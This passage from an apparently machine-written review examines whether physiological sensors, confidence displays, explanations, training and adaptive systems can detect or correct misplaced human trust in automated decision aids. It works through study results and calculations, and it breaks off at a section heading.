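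If abandonment is rare, warnings about it will have the same problem as the leak detector's alerts. Suppose operators give up on a system in 2% of the weeks they use it, and a model flags 80% of those weeks but also 10% of the others. Only about 14% of its warnings would be right. That might be good enough if a warning leads to a short conversation with the operator, but not if it changes how the system behaves.

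## Can body signals and eye movements warn that trust is falling?

Most models of trust detect a fall only after the operator gives a lower rating or starts overriding the machine. Sensors might detect the change sooner, without interrupting anyone, because doubt and stress can affect the body within seconds. In laboratories, researchers have estimated trust from sensor data with moderate accuracy, mainly for people whose data helped to build the model. There is much less evidence that sensors can warn of a fall in trust before the operator acts on it.

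### What the sensors record

| Sensor | What it records | Why it might follow trust | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Electrical activity of the brain, from electrodes on the scalp | Doubting a machine may take attention and effort | A harder task, anxiety, blinking |
| Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) | Oxygen in the blood near the brain's surface | Busier brain regions receive more oxygen | Any other hard thinking |
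| Skin conductance | How easily the skin carries a current, which rises with sweating | Working with a machine one distrusts may be stressful | Surprise, heat, movement |
| Heart and breathing sensors | The timing of heartbeats and breaths | Stress, as above | Effort, fear, talking |
| Eye tracking | Where people look, for how long, and the size of their pupils | People may check a machine more when they doubt it | A competing task, a change in lighting |

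Using skin and heart signals to measure trust relies on a link between distrust and stress. The review *Measurement of Trust in Automation* argues that these signals should work best in stressful situations, where a trusted partner would bring some relief, but that they are unlikely ever to be more than moderately related to trust. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* associates lower skin conductance with higher trust. But an operator at the gas plant might sweat because they distrust the leak detector, or because they trust it and it has just reported a leak.

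Heart rate is similarly ambiguous. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025), a study of automated driving, people given high-risk information beforehand started the ride more aroused. By the last part of a ride in which the car made errors, those given low-risk information had higher heart rates.

Brain signals linked to trust may also reflect mental workload. In *Detecting Trust Calibration Traits in AI with EEG Signals for Speech Deception*, 50 people used an AI aid to detect lies. Two brain rhythms, theta and alpha, were weaker when reported trust was higher. Qin, Prugsanapan and colleagues (2026) note in *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* that earlier research links theta and alpha activity at the front of the brain to mental workload. People may think less hard about advice they trust, or they may trust an aid more when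 the task is easy.

Some brain responses may be more specific. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* reports one that tracked whether people noticed an automated model's errors, and another that tracked how much they expected errors and correlated with their reported trust. These responses follow particular events, so a live system would have to know when the event happened. If the event is the system's own error, a system that could recognise it would not need EEG to detect it.

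Gaze is easier to interpret. *Keep Your Scanners Peeled* found a consistent relationship between trust and gaze in 35 people who did a visually demanding task while a simulated car drove itself. In other eye-tracking work, people looked more often and for longer at automation that was 50% accurate than at automation that was 95% accurate. But people can also look at a machine less because they are busy, as Patton's participants did even though their trust in it had not increased.

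### Recognising distrust from brain and skin signals

In *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines*, Akash, Hu and colleagues (2018) asked 48 people to imagine driving a car with an obstacle sensor. On each trial, the screen showed "obstacle detected" or "clear road". Participants chose to trust or distrust the report, then learned whether they had chosen correctly. The sensor was always right in one set of trials and right half the time, no better than chance, in another.

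The researchers recorded EEG and skin conductance, and had usable data from 45 people. For the first 40 trials, they split the recordings between each report and the person's choice into one-second pieces, about 129 per person. They labelled every piece from the reliable run "trust" and every piece from the faulty run "distrust", whatever the person had chosen. Responses from a large online sample supported this labelling on average, but the labels would be wrong for anyone who still trusted the faulty sensor.

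A classifier then sorted the pieces into the two kinds. Using the same 12 signal features for everyone, it was right 71.22% of the time on average, though accuracy for individuals ranged from 55% to almost 100%. With features chosen separately for each person, usually only four or five, the average rose to 78.55%. Guessing would have been right a little over half the time.

Akash and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each person's own data, even in the version that used the same 12 features for everyone. They chose those features using 33 people and checked them on the other 12 people, with similar accuracy. This is some evidence that the features are useful for other people, but each new person would first have to supply recordings from both a reliable and a faulty run.

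Two features of the design probably made the classifiers look better than they were. Each person used the reliable sensor in one run and the faulty one in the other, so a classifier could have distinguished the runs by anything that changed over time, such as tiredness or a drying electrode. Half the participants had the runs in the opposite order, but this does not solve the problem when each person has their own classifier. The researchers also divided the one-second pieces at random between training and testing, even though the pieces overlapped by half, so a test piece would usually share half its recording with a training piece.

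Choo and Nam (2022), in *Detecting Human Trust Calibration in Automation*, tested 13 people on a more flight-like task. Lu, in *Classifier + EEG*, explains that participants watched four dials in the Air Force Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a simulator for studying performance and workload. They counted the automation's failures or pressed a button to intervene. The automation varied in reliability, and participants were told that either "expert" or "novice" teams had developed it, which could change their trust even if the automation stayed the same.

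Choo and Nam converted the EEG recordings into images and gave them to a convolutional neural network, a model that is good at finding patterns in images. The network estimated trust and detected changes in trust more accurately than three other machine-learning methods, but 13 people are too few to show how well it would work in a cockpit. Lu cautions that applying the result to real Air Force operations would require a sample with a range of skills and backgrounds.

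### Six sensors and a satellite task

Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, collected far more information about each person. Twelve people supervised a simulated system that looked for troop movements in satellite data. Two new classifications appeared every 30 seconds. Participants could let a classification stand, or review three pieces of evidence and then agree or disagree. They also had to choose places on a map for the satellites to photograph, so reviewing evidence left less time for that task.

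Each person worked with four versions of the system on four days. Two versions were right 67% of the time and two were right 84% of the time. At each accuracy level, one version explained its confidence in terse, robotic language and the other in natural language. The task paused every 45 seconds so participants could rate their trust on a slider from 0 to 1. With eight ratings per trial and six trials per day, the 12 people gave 2,304 ratings.

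The researchers used every type of sensor in the table above, along with button clicks, personality surveys and personal details, which gave them about 680 measures. A selection method kept 320 of these on average, and the model predicted trust from their weighted sum. For each person and day, the researchers held back one random trial for testing. They repeated the whole process ten times, and the average Q² on the held-back trials was 0.64.

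Q² compares the model's errors with those of someone who always predicts the average rating:

Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences between the ratings and their average)

A perfect model has a Q² of 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average has a Q² of 0. A model can score well without predicting any change in trust. Suppose Mara rates an aid 0.9 and then 0.7, while Tom rates it 0.4 and then 0.2. The average is 0.55, and the squared differences from it add up to 0.29. A model that always predicts 0.8 for Mara and 0.3 for Tom is wrong by 0.1 each time, so its squared errors add up to 0.04. Its Q² is 1 − 0.04/0.29, or 0.86, even though it misses both falls in trust.

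The satellite model could easily have learned which participants were generally trusting. For each held-back trial, it was trained on the same person's other five trials with the same version of the system on the same day. A version of the model that Rindfuss and colleagues fitted to all the data used 14 facts about each participant's background, more than enough to tell 12 people apart. Graphs of individual participants show that the predictions tended to rise and fall with reported trust, so the model was doing more than recognising people, but the 0.64 does not show how much each ability contributed.

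The model's typical error was 0.13 on the 0-to-1 scale. In one of the ten tests, the errors were 0.15 and 0.21 for two people whose trust swung widely, and Rindfuss and colleagues acknowledge that the model does worse for such people. A warning would be most useful for these same people.

The model also estimated trust at the end of each 45-second period from signals recorded during that period, so it did not forecast trust in the next period. The measures available to it included a rating of how much the person had relied on the system, which a live warning could not use because the operator gave it only after each trial.

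### New people and new tasks

When Rindfuss and colleagues tested a sensor model on a person whose data they had left out of training, its predictions got worse. They attribute this to large differences between individuals. If this means a model needs hours of recordings from every operator, it would be hard to use at work.

Faruqe, Watkins and Medsker (2020), in *Monitoring Trust in Human-Machine Interactions for Public Sector Applications*, reanalysed the data from the obstacle-sensor experiment and came closer to a test on new people by assigning 31 people to training and 14 to validation. A neural network with ten features reached an average accuracy of 75%. But they calculated that figure by shuffling the data and dividing it into ten groups, which may have put recordings from the same person in both the training and test data. The 75% is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the network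 would be for people it wasn't trained on.

*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) used a stricter method called leave-one-subject-out, in which a model is trained on everyone except one person and tested on that person, repeating this for each participant. The signals were gaze, heart activity, skin conductance and skin temperature. The paper describes generalising from such bodily signals as a well-known challenge. Its participants were reading health information, which involves much less monitoring than supervising a machine.

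Qin and colleagues returned to the satellite task with ten people and used only EEG. Their model follows trust over time and allows for a complicated relationship between brain activity and trust. Its estimates correlated better with people's ratings than those of two simpler models, but its errors were not significantly smaller than those of the simpler model that also followed trust over time. The test again used new trials from people whose data had trained the model. The model also revised each estimate using signals recorded later in the trial, which improves estimates made afterwards but is impossible in a live warning.

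Signs of falling trust may be as hard to generalise across machines as across people. Hopko and Mehta (2021), in *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation*, point out that most research on brain activity and trust concerns decision aids or cyber technologies, and question how well the findings apply elsewhere. Distrust of a robot arm moving near one's head could well produce different brain activity from distrust of a label on a satellite image.

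### Do sensors give a warning before behaviour changes?

*Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction* (Shamszare and Choudhury, 2025) offers the closest thing to an advance warning. Sixty people used an app about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder and chose between an AI system's recommendation and a human's. Forty chose the AI's. The researchers recorded facial video and skin conductance, and tried to predict the choice from the data recorded six to three seconds before it.

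Their model was right in 10 of 12 test cases. Always predicting "AI" would have been right in 8, and a method that is right two-thirds of the time would get at least 10 right by luck about 18% of the time. Accuracy in the last three seconds was 9 out of 12. Shamszare and Choudhury suggest that signs of trust appear several seconds before a decision, but a difference of one case is too small to show that the earlier period gives better predictions.

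The 60 decisions came from 60 people, so the test cases probably involved new people, which is a strength. But someone who chooses a human's advice has not necessarily lost trust in the AI. Some participants may also have decided several seconds before pressing the button, in which case the sensors recorded a decision already made. The experiment did not follow anyone from trust to distrust, and neither the obstacle-sensor study nor the two satellite studies tested whether estimated trust fell before people changed how they used the system.

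Any such warning would also have to improve on signals that are easier to collect. An operator who begins to doubt the leak detector will probably check the pipes more often before ignoring it, and software could count those checks without attaching anything to the operator. In the satellite model fitted to all the data, the selection method kept 11 of 16 measures based mostly on clicks and timing, but only 35 of 125 from EEG and 10 of 37 from eye tracking. Many of the sensor measures overlap, so these shares do not show how useful each source was. Rindfuss and colleagues propose removing sensors to find out how few are enough, and the most informative comparison would be with a version that uses none.

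*PPTP* (2025), a study of people working with robots, found that adding a measure of performance improved trust predictions for several combinations of body signals. The model was 78.8% accurate using only performance and heart signals. Adding skin conductance raised accuracy only slightly, to 80.2%.

A better experiment would let operators stop using an aid whenever they liked. Researchers would decide beforehand which body signals and eye movements should trigger a warning. They would then count how many of the operators' decisions to stop were predicted, and how early, and compare the results with those from a rule based only on checking and overrides.

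### What could a system do with a warning?

Suppose a sensor-based detector has the same error rates as the model of abandonment imagined earlier: it flags 80% of real losses of trust and 10% of all other intervals. Over 1,000 short intervals, 20 of them with a real loss, it would give these results:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust falls | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Trust does not fall | 98 | 882 | 980 |
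| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

As before, only about 14% of the warnings are real. If each interval lasts 45 seconds, the system gives a warning about every seven minutes over twelve and a half hours.

Current sensors might do worse. The personal classifiers in the obstacle-sensor experiment correctly labelled 83% of the "distrust" pieces but also labelled 27% of the "trust" pieces as distrust. A detector with those rates would give about 17 true warnings and 266 false ones, so only 6% of its warnings would be true.

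Requiring a second signal would help if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. Suppose the system warns only when the sensors and a separate measure of checking both indicate a loss, and each has the original 80% and 10% rates. It would give about 13 true warnings and 10 false ones, so more than half would be real, but it would miss seven losses instead of four. In practice, a busy night could easily trigger both signals at once, which would make the improvement smaller.

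Even a correct warning that trust is falling doesn't show whether it should fall. If half of the 16 real losses followed faults in the leak detector, only 8 of the 114 warnings would concern a loss of trust that should be reversed. Akash and colleagues say that mistaking trust for distrust would arguably do little harm, because the system would aim to increase trust. But increasing trust is a bad aim when the machine is faulty. In their experiment, the faulty sensor was right only half the time, so reassuring people about it would not have helped them choose correctly.

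The safest responses are therefore useful whether or not the warning is true. The leak detector could run a self-test and show the operator the result. If it fails, the operator was right to doubt it, and if it passes, they have a good reason to trust it again. With 98 false warnings for every 16 true ones, even a response that always works is worthwhile only if the benefit of dealing with a real loss of trust is more than about six times the harm of a needless response. A ten-second test might meet that standard, but taking control away from the operator or hiding alerts probably would not.

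The absence of a warning is not reassuring either, because an operator who trusts a broken detector may show no signs of stress or falling trust.

Sensors also create problems for the people who wear them. Rindfuss and colleagues say that wearing all six in a real workplace is unrealistic, that long use can be uncomfortable, and that regular use depends on operators accepting them. Faruqe and colleagues suggest putting sensors in the headsets and wristbands of call-centre staff, and warning both employee and supervisor early when an experienced employee becomes unsure of the machine's information. A supervisor who took those warnings at face value could wrongly conclude that the employee was anxious or uncooperative.

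Shamszare and Choudhury propose using their method to detect stress, fear and inattentiveness at work, as well as trust. They told their volunteers how they would use the data before asking for consent, and gave each a $40 gift card. An employee may find it much harder to refuse, especially if the supervisor who receives the warnings also decides on promotions. Sending warnings only to the operator, and letting the operator switch the sensors off, would reduce that pressure.

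## Do confidence displays, explanations and training correct misplaced trust?

Employers can also try to correct trust without tracking it, by giving every operator the same display, explanation or training. These measures are simpler than sensors, but some only raise or lower trust in everything the aid produces. It would be better if operators followed the aid when it is right and rejected it when it is wrong.

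### Confidence displays

A confidence display shows how likely each of the aid's answers is to be right, so that the operator knows when to follow it. If Mara judges 70% of sensor readings correctly on her own, she should follow the leak detector whenever it is more than 70% likely to be right.

Mara gets 70 of 100 readings right on her own. If the display shows 80% confidence for these readings and the detector is right on 80, following it gives her 10 more correct answers. If the detector is right on only 60, following it gives her 10 fewer. If the display shows 60% but the detector is right on 80, she will sensibly ignore it and miss out on 10 correct answers. Inaccurate confidence figures therefore cause misuse or disuse even when the operator uses them perfectly.

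In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 126 people had to identify the US city in a photograph. They answered, saw an AI system's answer and confidence, and answered again. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence differed.

| Average confidence shown | How often people adopted the AI's advice | Accuracy gained from the advice |
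|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI noticed that its confidence was too high. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) reports that showing confidence made people more likely to follow wrong advice when the AI was overconfident, and less likely when its confidence was appropriate.

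As with trust, it is not enough for displayed confidence to be correct on average. A display that always shows the detector's average reliability doesn't help Mara decide which verdicts to doubt. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) uses "discrimination" for the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. It found that AI confidence had poor discrimination on some sets of questions.

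People can learn to correct misleading confidence if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI's answers were right, using only its stated confidence. They learned the result after each of 50 trials. Li and Steyvers modelled how people interpret the number:

ln[*v* / (1 − *v*)] = *b* + *w* × ln[*c* / (1 − *c*)]

Here *c* is the AI's stated confidence, and *v* is the person's estimate of the chance that the answer is right. *b* is the person's general trust in the AI, and *w* is how much attention they pay to its stated confidence. At the start, *b* averaged 0.60 and *w* 0.69. Someone with those values would treat a stated 50% as about 65%, and a stated 70% as about 77%. After each trial, the model adjusts *b* and *w* in proportion to how surprising the result was.

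When people worked with an overconfident AI, their judgements improved from 55% correct in the first 10 trials to 87% in the last 10. They learned to tell its wrong answers from its right ones, accepting 62% of the wrong ones at first but only 19% by the end, when they also accepted 92% of the right ones. The hardest pattern to learn was that of an AI that was more often right when its confidence was low, which 44% of people failed to learn.

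The conditions were unusually good for learning. People had no other task, and the confidence scores separated right from wrong answers so well that a perfect judge would have scored 97%. Operators who rarely find out whether an alert was real would probably learn much more slowly.

### What language models know and what users think they know

The language models behind chatbots usually convey confidence in words. They also assign each possible answer a probability that users normally do not see. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared these probabilities with users' estimates of whether the answers were right. The 301 participants saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, all now several generations old.

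Steyvers and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities scored 75% to 78%, but users who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% to 60%. Users also thought the models were more accurate than they were.

The researchers then varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when the wording was simply "sure". Longer explanations also raised confidence, but people who read them were no better at recognising right answers than people who saw only the answer and a statement of certainty (scores of 54% and 57% respectively).

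One possible cause is training on human preferences. If people prefer long, detailed answers, this training may make models more convincing without making them more accurate. The problem extends beyond length. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) found that advice raised people's confidence under every rhetorical pattern it tested, including those that did not improve accuracy.

To estimate the effect of better wording, Steyvers and colleagues selected the responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. For these responses, participants estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Yet their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right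 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

Better-matched trust could still be valuable to someone who can get help elsewhere. An operator who reads "I am not sure" can send a technician to look, but the test participants could not.

### Explanations

An explanation should let the operator spot a wrong answer by revealing a bad reason for it, but a fluent explanation can also make a wrong answer more persuasive.

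Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced. An AI that was right 75% of the time advised them, and half also saw its explanations. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of incorrect advice they rejected fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, but this difference could be due to chance.

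Overall accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points, but this does not show that people became better at judging the advice. If an aid has reliability *r*,

change in accuracy = *r* × (increase in following right advice) − (1 − *r*) × (increase in following wrong advice)

Anything that makes people agree more with a mostly accurate aid tends to improve their score. Here, the 3-point gain comes from 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3. The best group averaged 66.9%, but participants would have scored 75% by accepting all the advice.

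Mishra and colleagues also tried showing separate verdicts based on the car's photographs and its specifications. People followed correct advice more often, but they rejected only 35.8% of wrong advice, down from 41.9%. Their accuracy rose by 2.2 points, but the gain was not statistically significant. Even if that gain is real, the display would do more harm than good if following wrong advice were more than 2.4 times as harmful as rejecting correct advice.

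People were more willing to accept the advice when they saw that the two verdicts agreed. The researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. The participants' mistake was understandable, because agreement between separate sources is often good evidence elsewhere.

Whether an explanation helps also depends on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of help on visual puzzles and on logic questions from the US law school admission test. Each group had 20 students, who answered 10 questions with AI advice that was right on six. Some saw the AI's explanation, while others saw the probability it assigned to each answer.

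| Task and help | Agreed with right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles: explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions: explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the visual puzzles, probabilities seem to have helped students correct the AI's errors much more than explanations did. But each group had only 80 chances to correct an error, and the differences across the four kinds of AI help were not quite statistically significant (*p* = .055). The explanations and probabilities also came from different AI models, so the groups may have faced different wrong answers. Because the puzzles were hard, some students may have recognised an error without being able to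 find the right answer.

The probabilities contained information that the students failed to use. Cohen and colleagues considered a rule that accepted the AI's answer when its probability was much higher than the next-highest, and otherwise kept the student's answer. They calculated that this rule would have scored 69.5%, though they devised it after collecting the data.

In an earlier study, Cohen and colleagues showed 27 students the AI's answers to visual puzzles before its explanations. Seeing the answers raised the students' accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. Adding the explanations left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but made the students more confident.

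On the logic questions, explanations helped students accept right advice and correct wrong advice. (The paper gives identical test statistics for error correction and final accuracy, so one set may be a copying error.) Probabilities helped less there, partly because the model often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no form of help was best in every case.

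The difference probably arises because readers can check a written argument against a written question, but have to translate a verbal explanation of a visual pattern back into shapes before they can check it. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that reliance depends more on whether people can verify a claim than on whether they receive an explanation. They also cite a study in which inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance specifically on wrong answers.

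Other results fit this account. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, found that written reasoning made people more likely to make mistakes when the AI was wrong, while highlighting parts of the text did not. Highlighting directs people to evidence without giving them an argument for a conclusion. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) in which showing where and why an AI might fail improved reliance more than general explanations did.

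### Disclosing an aid's limits

Telling people about an aid's weaknesses should help them recognise when to doubt it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asking 418 members of the British public to rate an AI's predictions about 15 skin lesions. Before starting, some saw how slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction. Other groups saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions, or no examples.

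After accounting for pre-existing differences, the warning had no clear effect on people's overall trust in the system. They rated individual predictions differently from people who saw no examples, but the effects on calibration were inconsistent.

The set of 15 cases appeared to matter much more than the introductory information. It accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust ratings and the AI's performance, compared with about 3% for the introductory information. However, the AI's performance also varied between sets, so someone who rated every prediction 70 out of 100 would look well calibrated on one set and badly calibrated on another. The set accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves, so the 31% exaggerates how much people noticed the differences in performance.

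Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases. Participants did not learn the correct diagnoses, so they had little basis for improvement.

More specific warnings can change behaviour, but not always for the better. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told another 126 people whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or about right, and gave them feedback on 10 practice photographs. This time, 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident. They adopted its advice 46% of the time, compared with 70% in the first experiment. By the study's measures, misuse fell from 41% to 32%, but disuse rose from 73% to 80%. The gain in accuracy barely changed, from 7.2 to 8.0 points.

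People who were warned about the AI's confidence trusted both the confidence and the answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before. They should have discounted only the confidence. Even people who learned that the AI was underconfident ended up trusting its answers less than people who had not been told. Correcting the displayed confidence would be better than warning people about it, since the group that saw correct confidence in the first experiment gained 11.9 points.

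A warning can also have no effect or increase trust. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's confidence in their decisions averaged 5.78 out of 7 whether or not they saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. Explaining a detector's errors raised trust in a study by Dzindolet and colleagues, perhaps because the explanation made the errors seem excusable.

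### Making people think first

Designers can also make it harder to accept advice without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to do this with an AI that suggested healthier ingredients for meals. Some people had to answer before seeing the advice, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and others saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison groups saw the advice and an explanation immediately. After exclusions, the study had data from 199 people.

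The AI was right 75% of the time. When it identified the wrong ingredient to replace, 64% of answers in the comparison groups followed it, against 48% in the groups that had to think first. The share of correct answers in these cases rose from 8% to 27%, still well below the 49% achieved by people with no AI.

Overall accuracy at identifying the ingredient was almost the same, at 56% and 57%. These averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. People therefore resisted wrong advice better but made less use of right advice. Because right advice was three times as common, the small loss in accuracy when the AI was right nearly cancelled the large gain when it was wrong. The change would be worthwhile if following wrong advice were especially harmful, or if the AI were wrong more often.

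The three methods did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first is better than waiting. All three improved people's ability to identify the ingredient when the AI was wrong. But only people who enjoyed effortful thinking improved significantly at the full task, which included choosing a replacement. They also liked these designs less than the simpler ones.

Forced reflection takes time and attention. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental workload and reduce performance. A 30-second delay might be acceptable when someone is choosing a meal but dangerous when a gas alarm sounds.

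### Practising with failures

Experiencing a failure in training might teach operators to keep checking. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, the aid missed faults for some of them, while others were only told that it might fail.

Participants who experienced missed alarms in training later checked the alarm function more carefully and made fewer omission errors. But they were no better at checking the aid's diagnoses, and made as many commission errors as the others. Operators who need to check both alarms and diagnoses should probably practise with wrong diagnoses too. Skitka's lesson about errors would not be enough on its own either, since it reduced only commission errors.

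Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that experiencing failures had stronger effects than experiencing good performance. But the effect of a few failures in training may fade over months of reliable operation, and the laboratory and online studies that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed cannot show how quickly this happens at work.

Guo and Yang's trust model gives a rough estimate of how trust recovers after training failures. With the values used earlier, three training failures lower predicted trust from 0.67 to 0.33. After 200 successes in a row, predicted trust is 0.95, compared with 0.99 for someone who had the same successes but no training failures. This recovery is reasonable if the aid is that reliable. But if trust returns because the operator has forgotten a rare and dangerous weakness, the operator needs refresher training that includes practice on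 that failure.

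## Do people perform better when a system adapts to their trust?

Most displays and explanations stay the same however much the operator trusts the aid. An adaptive system repeatedly estimates that trust, compares the estimate with its own current reliability, and changes what it shows or does. If Mara starts ignoring good alerts from the leak detector, it could show her the raw pressure readings. If Tom accepts every verdict in heavy rain, it could warn him that rain affects the sensors.

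*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* notes that continually monitoring extra information can increase workload. An adaptive system could show this information only when people trust the system too much or too little. In experiments, adaptive systems have changed people's behaviour more clearly than they have improved results.

### A robot that chooses how much to show

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built a complete trust-based feedback loop for a simulated building search. Participants searched 15 buildings per mission, and half the buildings contained gunmen. Before each search, a robot reported whether gunmen were present and recommended light or heavy armour. Its reports were right 70% of the time. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but participants who met gunmen while wearing light armour received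 a 20-second penalty.

The robot had three levels of transparency. At the low level it gave only its report and recommendation. The medium level added a bar showing how much danger its sensor had detected, and the high level added seven thermal images from inside the building.

The researchers first collected data from 196 people who used each level for a whole mission. They used these data to fit a partially observable Markov decision process, a model for choosing actions when some relevant information is hidden. In this model, the hidden information is the person's trust and workload, each of which is either high or low. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and what the robot does. The model estimates trust from whether the person follows the recommendation, and workload from how long they take to respond.

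After each response, the model updates its belief about trust:

new chance of high trust = *pd*ₕ / [*pd*ₕ + (1 − *p*)*d*ₗ]

Here *p* is the predicted chance that trust is high, and *d*ₕ and *d*ₗ are the chances of that response when trust is high and when it is low. The fitted model starts with an 87.1% chance of high trust. Suppose that 90% of people with high trust keep it after seeing the robot's next report, and 40% of those with low trust gain it. These two figures are invented, but the others come from the fitted model. Then *p* is 0.871 × 0.9 + 0.129 × 0.4, or 0.836. If the person rejects the recommendation, *d*ₕ is 2.13% and *d*ₗ is 99.71%, so the chance of high trust falls to about 10%. If they accept it, the chance rises above 99.9%.

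"Trust" in this model therefore depends almost entirely on whether the person agreed with the robot in their latest decision. Someone who spots a gunman in the thermal images and rightly overrules the robot counts as having low trust.

The controller then picks the display with the best expected reward over the coming searches. The reward combines the seconds lost to searching and injuries with the seconds spent deciding. Akash and colleagues tested three weightings. One counted the two equally, and the others counted search and injury time about 10 and 19 times as heavily as decision time. With equal weighting, the controller never showed the thermal images, because they took too long to read. With the other two, it showed them when the estimated probability of high trust was very high, to discourage people from following the robot blindly.

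Two further experiments, with 100 and 97 people after exclusions, compared these policies with fixed displays. Always showing the images led to the best decisions, and simpler displays led to faster ones. All three adaptive policies fell between always showing the images and showing only the recommendation, in both decision quality and speed. The adaptive policy with the middle weighting led to better decisions than a fixed medium display, but people took longer to make them.

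This compromise between speed and accuracy may be useful, but it doesn't show that tracking trust helped. Showing the images for randomly chosen buildings would probably also give results between the two extremes, and no group tried that.

The task's time penalties also limited the benefit of higher trust. When the robot reported no gunmen, there was still a 30% chance it was wrong. Choosing light armour then took an average of 9 seconds (3 plus 30% of 20), against 7 for heavy armour. Someone who saw only the recommendation should therefore have worn heavy armour whatever the robot advised. To do better, people needed more information about the building, which may be why the images helped so much.

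### Warning people who rely on the wrong party

Okamura and Yamada's method, set out in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, compares the machine's chance of doing a task correctly with the person's, and needs no model of hidden states. Using the machine when the person would do better by hand counts as over-trust, and working by hand when the machine would do better counts as under-trust. A cue prompts the person to reconsider if they make the wrong choice in the current task and made it in at least one of the previous two.

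They tested it with a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, people could use automatic inspection or examine the photograph themselves. Automatic inspection was 90% accurate until a storm began, then 50% accurate. Everyone could see a reliability meter throughout. Some people also received a cue when the method detected over-trust: a warning triangle, a falling tone, a drone with cartoon eyes, or the words "This choice might not be a good idea."

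Of the 194 people who took part, 116 finished enough inspections to count. Okamura (2020), in *Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation*, gives the full results. The written message worked best:

| | Good weather | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected by hand, no cue | 15% | 22% |
| Inspected by hand, written cue | 17% | 63% |
| Accuracy, no cue | 86% | 60% |
| Accuracy, written cue | 87% | 72% |

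Accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups. On a separate measure of how well people and drone together distinguished potholes from clear road, the group with the written cue did significantly better than the group with no cue. The 12-point gain in accuracy is also about what one would expect. Manual inspection was about 86% accurate in the storm, so switching 41% of inspections to it from a method that is right half the time should add about 15 points.

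The meter alone barely changed what people did, even though it showed the drop in reliability. But the comparison does not isolate the benefit of adapting, because sending everyone a message when the storm began, saying they would now do better by hand, might have worked just as well. People may also have obeyed the message without changing their opinion of the drone.

In a second experiment, with 70 people, the weather changed twice and cues could also correct under-trust. Among those who began in good weather, people with cues inspected 19% of checkpoints by hand at first, 50% in the storm and 22% after it cleared. People without cues inspected 23%, 28% and 26%. Okamura compared each group's performance across weather conditions but did not directly test whether people with cues performed better than people without them.

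In the third experiment, 32 people steered a drone along a course, with an autopilot they could override at any time. Those who received cues strayed an average of 2.39 metres from the centre line, compared with 3.51 metres for those who did not, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = .06). The autopilot alone averaged 2.72 metres, so people without cues would have done better on average if they had never overridden it.

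This depends on knowing whether the person or the machine is currently better at the task. The experimenters knew because they controlled the weather and had measured manual performance. At the gas plant, someone would have to estimate both, and a wrong estimate would steer operators towards the worse choice.

### Different explanations for doubters and believers

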